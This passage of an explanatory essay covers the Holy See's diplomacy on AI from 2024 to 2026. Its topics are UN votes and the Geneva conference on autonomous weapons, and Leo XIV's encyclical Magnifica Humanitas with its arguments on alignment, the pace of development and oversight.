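Supporters of a ban have the weakest reply to the objection that compliance would be hard to verify. Two drones can be physically identical even though only one needs an operator's approval to fire, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot learn from the outside what a drone's software permits. Traceable decisions would help investigators after an attack if the state that carried it out agreed to open its records. A ban would still change what governments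 could openly buy and what manufacturers could sell, but it could not offer the confidence that inspections give under some other arms treaties.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, six months before the summit. Austria led the effort that year and in the following two years. These resolutions are recommendations and do not require any state to give up a weapon.

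| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | G7 members not in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | None voted against or abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | None voted against or abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States voted against |

Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The votes suggest that Francis had more persuading to do among Italy's guests in Puglia than among the G7 members. In 2024 India abstained and the Emirates no longer did, but nothing connects either change with the pope's speech, and Türkiye abstained again.

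Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states were among the states that abstained in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. All of them supported Western security policy and had reason to fear Russia. Their governments may have been unwilling to encourage limits that Moscow would ignore. By 2025, Poland was the only one of them that still abstained.

Supporting a resolution also committed governments to less than supporting a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that December that the 2024 text had passed its first vote, in the Assembly's disarmament committee, by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions. The resolution set up informal consultations rather than negotiations, and 96 states attended them in May 2025. The G7 members had voted for discussion but had not led the campaign for new law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, listed none of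 them among the sponsors of the 2025 resolution.

The United States then changed sides. On 1 December 2025 it voted against the resolution with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The text was mild, calling on the CCW's members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The American delegation also opposed a wider resolution on military AI that day, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It objected to starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025.

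In a third vote that day, even closer to the pope's theme, the Assembly demanded that states keep human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations recorded France, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against. The three governments had said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Since they had already accepted the substance of the rule, their votes suggest that they objected to the Assembly imposing it.

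In 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The majority has stayed almost the same size since 2024, but its votes have not led to negotiations.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The forum for such negotiations has been the CCW, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch blamed India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular for using this rule to hold up progress after 2014. The Holy See has no vote in the General Assembly but is a full party to the CCW. It therefore formally has the same power as Russia to block a decision in Geneva, though it cannot force one through.

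In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from one session to the next. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

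In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, although some reports say the target was only to start negotiations by then. He repeated his appeal in a video message to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. He wanted a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as quoted by Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

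Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. No G7 member co-sponsored the proposal. According to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating binding rules, and the United States was among those opposed. The social media headline for the Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel and Russia as opponents.

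*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold's employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the main events agrees with the news agencies' reports. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority supported the original plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegates had put brackets around all its operative parts to mark disagreement. On Friday a draft appeared for a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room seemed to understand. Supporters then gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

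At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. The conference adopted that version, with a 2028 deadline. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had refused the word "negotiate". He expected the next stage to work out which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones states could regulate.

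Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners were much harsher. Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

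A comparison of the old and new mandates partly supports both sides. The experts of 2023 could formulate only elements of an instrument, and governments have now agreed to draft the instrument itself, which is progress, although it took three years. But the parties have not decided whether the document will be binding, and any of them can still refuse the final text. Guterres missed his target on either reading of it. On Francis's request, the conference produced no ban on use and no commitment to a particular degree of human control.

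Leo XIV continued Francis's push, and ABC News listed him among those urging quick action before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. In the same report, activists said that drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.

Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to make them outside the CCW. A group of countries did this for cluster bombs when CCW talks stalled, negotiating a separate treaty that they adopted in 2008. The Holy See belonged to the small core that organised it. A majority can finish a treaty this way without Russia's consent, but cannot make Russia join. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the cluster bomb treaty, and both sides in Ukraine have used the weapon since 2022.

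## The Vatican's AI diplomacy after the summit

In the ten months between the G7 summit and his death, Francis put his case on AI to new audiences, including religious leaders in Hiroshima and heads of government in Paris. Leo XIV, who succeeded him in May 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical and revised some of what Francis had taught about it.

### Francis's last months

On 9 and 10 July 2024 the Pontifical Academy for Life and partners from other religions held a meeting on AI and peace in Hiroshima. Leaders of eleven religions attended. Buddhists, Hindus and members of other Asian religions signed the Rome Call there. In a message to the meeting, Francis asked the participants to show the world that they were united in defending human dignity in an age of machines, and he repeated his appeal about autonomous weapons. Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI, which few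 people outside laboratories had used when the Call appeared in 2020.

The Vatican's fullest treatment of AI under Francis was *Antiqua et Nova*, published on 28 January 2025. The Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued it with his approval. It argues that "intelligence" means different things in a person and in a machine. Engineers call a system intelligent when it performs tasks that would require intelligence in a human. The document argues that human intelligence also involves a body, relationships and a desire for truth, so AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

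Progress in AI does little to weaken this argument, because the argument does not depend on finding a task that machines cannot do. For the same reason, it is of limited help to legislators. A law on AI mostly has to deal with what systems do and whom they harm, and people who disagree about the nature of intelligence could still agree on every clause.

Francis next wrote to the AI Action Summit, which Macron hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. He repeated his G7 warning against limiting our view of the world to what numbers can express. He also asked the leaders to let poorer countries use AI for their development and to protect their languages and cultures. About sixty countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Francis went into hospital on 14 February and died on 21 April.

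### A new pope and an old name

On 8 May 2025 the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, an American who had been a missionary and bishop in Peru. He took the name Leo XIV, and two days later he told the cardinals that he had chosen it mainly because of Leo XIII. Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on factory workers, *Rerum Novarum*, had defended fair wages and the right to form unions. The new pope thought that AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new dangers for human dignity, justice and work.

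Technology executives were among the first people Leo addressed about AI. They met Vatican officials in the Apostolic Palace in June 2025, at a conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance. In his message, Leo called AI a great tool but warned that misuse could harm children and young people in particular, according to Fortune (2025). Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported that at another conference that December he asked developers to make sure AI does not simply "accumulate wealth and power in the hands of a few".

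Leo did not put these requests to the G7. He dated his June message to the executives the last day of the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, where the Holy See was not among the guests. He also did not attend the 2026 summit, which France hosted at Évian that June. *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026) described Leo's September trip to Paris, Lourdes and Metz as his first to France as pope.

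### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. He presented it himself, which ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) called an unusual step. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies how neural networks work internally, spoke at the launch. He said AI might replace human labour on a very large scale, and he asked for pressure from outside the industry. "We need informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing," he said, according to PBS News.

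An encyclical has more authority than a note from two departments, and this one raised the standing of Francis's G7 address in Puglia by listing it, in note 123, among the Church's authoritative texts on AI. Leo kept much of the address's substance, including the special dignity of human beings, the need for people to answer for grave decisions, and the fear that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. He changed the account of what AI is and went further than Francis on who controls it and how fast they develop it.

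In paragraph 98, Leo writes that people "cultivate" AI systems more than they "build" them. This is closer to how neural networks work than Francis's picture of written rules, since a gardener chooses the seed and soil but does not shape each leaf. The image was already common in the industry. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credited Olah with saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The similarity suggests that the drafters had been listening to people who make these systems, though it does not show that Olah influenced the text.

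Francis had called AI "above all else a tool". Leo writes in paragraph 104 that it is not merely a tool for people to use well. For example, a company might design a chatbot to keep lonely teenagers talking. Parents can make good use of it by setting a time limit, but the company has already decided how the chatbot will respond when a child tries to leave. Francis had also denied that technology is neutral, so Leo was clarifying Francis's position more than reversing it.

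He still uses the word, however. In October 2026 he told a meeting at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons". The two statements are compatible, because in October he was arguing against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He feared that this would leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". For instance, if an AI purchasing agent were legally a person and cheated a supplier, the supplier might have to sue software that owned nothing, while the company that profited kept the money.

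Paragraph 106 discusses the speed of development, which Francis did not address in Puglia. Leo holds that a slower pace may be the responsible choice. The paragraph on cultivation helps to explain why. Developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training, and they have a reason to cut the tests short if a rival is about to release a competing model. Leo does not say how much slower development should be, or who should slow down first.

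Leo's most original argument, in paragraph 107, concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. He argues that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. Even if a company's chatbot followed the company's principles in every conversation, hundreds of millions of people would be getting advice on marriage, illness and death from a system whose principles a small staff had selected.

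A few people also define Catholic teaching, but Catholics know what the Church teaches and can leave it, whereas a job applicant may never learn which values an employer's screening software follows. A better objection to Leo's point is that somebody has to choose a chatbot's principles, and a worldwide vote on them is hard to imagine. His point is easier to act on as a demand that companies publish their principles and let outsiders challenge them. Technical work on alignment remains just as important, since a system that nobody can steer is dangerous whoever chose its values.

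The encyclical's best-known demand, in paragraph 110, is that people "disarm" AI. Leo wants AI not just removed from weapons but freed from the race for dominance between states or companies. Bloomberg News' *Pope says AI should be disarmed to avoid dominating humanity* (2026) also stressed his wish to free the technology from monopoly control. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), given at the launch, Leo conceded that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention. He compared the task with nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long campaigned.

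The comparison works for the race itself, since each competitor may want to slow down but fears that the others will not. It is less helpful for the remedy, because governments can dismantle a warhead and have no civilian use for it, while a model that helps an army plan an attack may also help a hospital read scans. Leo acknowledged this when he added that disarming was not enough and that people also had to build.

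### From the launch to December 2026

The Vatican followed the encyclical with a summit on AI and nuclear disarmament, held from 14 to 16 July in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, according to Adibuah (2026) in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*. In September, Leo asked an international conference in Rome to make technology serve human dignity and the common good, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*.

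By then several AI companies, including Anthropic, had themselves called for a slowdown, while President Trump dismissed the fear of AI escaping human control as a "hoax". On 28 September, on the flight back from France, a reporter asked Leo whether AI could wipe out humanity. He replied that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and people should take them seriously. He also said that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia was promoting safety guardrails for AI while opposing government regulation.

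On the plane, Leo proposed that political leaders, AI companies and social organisations meet. He did not ask for an agreed pause in the training of more powerful systems. His position therefore lies between Trump's and that of the campaigners who want development to stop, and it is close to what some of the companies were already saying.

He also told the reporters that the Vatican had set up its own commission on AI and that many people had contacted it since the encyclical. He described the commission's work as dialogue, study and research aimed at keeping AI from reaching a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation".

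The commission met outside experts at the Vatican on 30 October. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. In 2025 the institute published a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people, until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. Benanti signed the statement. Speakers at the meeting included Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), Russell called the current path of AI development untenable, and Tegmark suggested recommendations the commission could make.

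*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), in the official Italian text, begins by quoting Francis's G7 address and says that its words are more relevant than ever. Leo argued that people can still choose the future of AI and may reject some uses of it, that machines are not persons, that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that the benefits of AI must reach those most in need. He also said that the world already knows many of the right principles but lacks institutions to apply them. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to hold people accountable, so that those harmed by AI can obtain a remedy.

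The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) took its headline from this last point, though Leo had said "perhaps the most urgent". This was a change of emphasis for the Vatican, which had put much of its work on AI since 2020 into finding signatories for the Rome Call's principles. Leo was now saying that agreement on principles was no longer the main difficulty. Francis had moved in the same direction with his 2023 treaty proposal.

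Leo's first point also bears on the question of a pause. He said that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. A regulator who applied that strictly would have to block the release of any model whose developers could not explain what it might do. Leo did not propose such a rule or say who would decide whether developers had foreseen enough.

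Leo made his last major appeal of the year on the subject on 2 December, eleven days after the Geneva weapons conference had ended without a commitment to negotiate a ban. He received participants in the 20th World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, which met in Rome to discuss nuclear threats, the climate and AI. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument of peace'* reported that he encouraged them to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace". Peace laureates, like popes, can draw attention to a cause, but few of them hold an office with power over AI.

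### What the Vatican can achieve

A pope can impose rules on AI only in Vatican City, which adopted some at the end of 2024. Elsewhere, the Holy See cannot fine a company or inspect a data centre, so the pope depends on persuasion and on important people accepting his invitations.

Between May and October 2026 the Vatican shared a platform with a leading AI company and with an organisation that wants to stop such companies from building their most ambitious systems. Governments are harder to bring together, above all those of the United States and China, whose companies lead the AI race that Leo wants to end. The Holy See has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, and Leo's criticism of the Iran war and US migration policy has put him at odds with Trump. When reporters asked Leo what the two countries should do about AI, he answered without naming either.

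Popes have settled conflicts between states before. Argentina and Chile came close to war in 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel, accepted John Paul II as mediator and signed a treaty in 1984. But both countries were largely Catholic, both wanted a way out of the conflict, and the dispute was over a border, none of which is true of the competition over AI.

*Rerum Novarum* offers a more hopeful precedent. Leo XIII could not make factory owners raise wages, but Catholic trade unions and political parties drew on his letter for decades, and some helped write labour laws. Brookings thought it unclear how much Leo XIV's words would affect governments and businesses, but noted that 1.4 billion Catholics give him a platform unlike any other leader's. Such influence works slowly, through voters, managers and legislators, while AI has changed a great deal in only the two and a half years since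 Francis spoke in Puglia.

Vagueness is the easiest charge to support. The passages on pace and disarmament in *Magnifica Humanitas* do not specify which models a government should restrict or what powers an inspector should have. Leo answered at the launch that the Church does "not possess technical answers" and does not want to displace those with expertise. This is reasonable for a text meant to last for decades. It is less convincing for his October request for international institutions, because governments that agree they need an institution usually disagree about its powers, membership and funding. He has been specific on some questions, and a legislator who follows him would have to vote against legal personhood for AI and against letting a machine decide to kill.

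Other critics find the Vatican too fearful of technology. When Leo asked AI developers in November 2025 to cultivate moral discernment, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard builds AI products for the Catholic Church, told Religion News Service that "fear is not what people need from the pope right now". He argued that a pope who appealed for a halt would be "wasting his time", because China and the United States are racing for military and economic advantage.

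Sanders may be right about a unilateral pause, but Leo has not asked for one, and rivals can still reach some agreements. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to explore a way of notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The charge of hostility to technology is also hard to reconcile with what Leo said at the launch, where he praised engineers whose work could relieve "immense suffering" and told his audience not to fear AI.

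Anthropic's presence at the launch raised the opposite concern, that the Vatican is too close to the industry. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Leo repeatedly criticised AI companies in a text he presented alongside one of their founders. The magazine explained the invitation as part of the Vatican's decade-long effort to talk with Silicon Valley about AI's harm to people. Leo's defenders can say that the company's presence did not soften the text. Paragraph 107 applies to Anthropic as much as to its competitors, since the company trains its models on principles written largely by its own staff.

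Still, a company benefits from appearing beside a pope whatever the document says, and it can welcome criticism in general without changing a product. The Rome Call had the same weakness. The independent oversight that Leo asked for in October would partly remedy this, provided the companies did not choose their own overseers.
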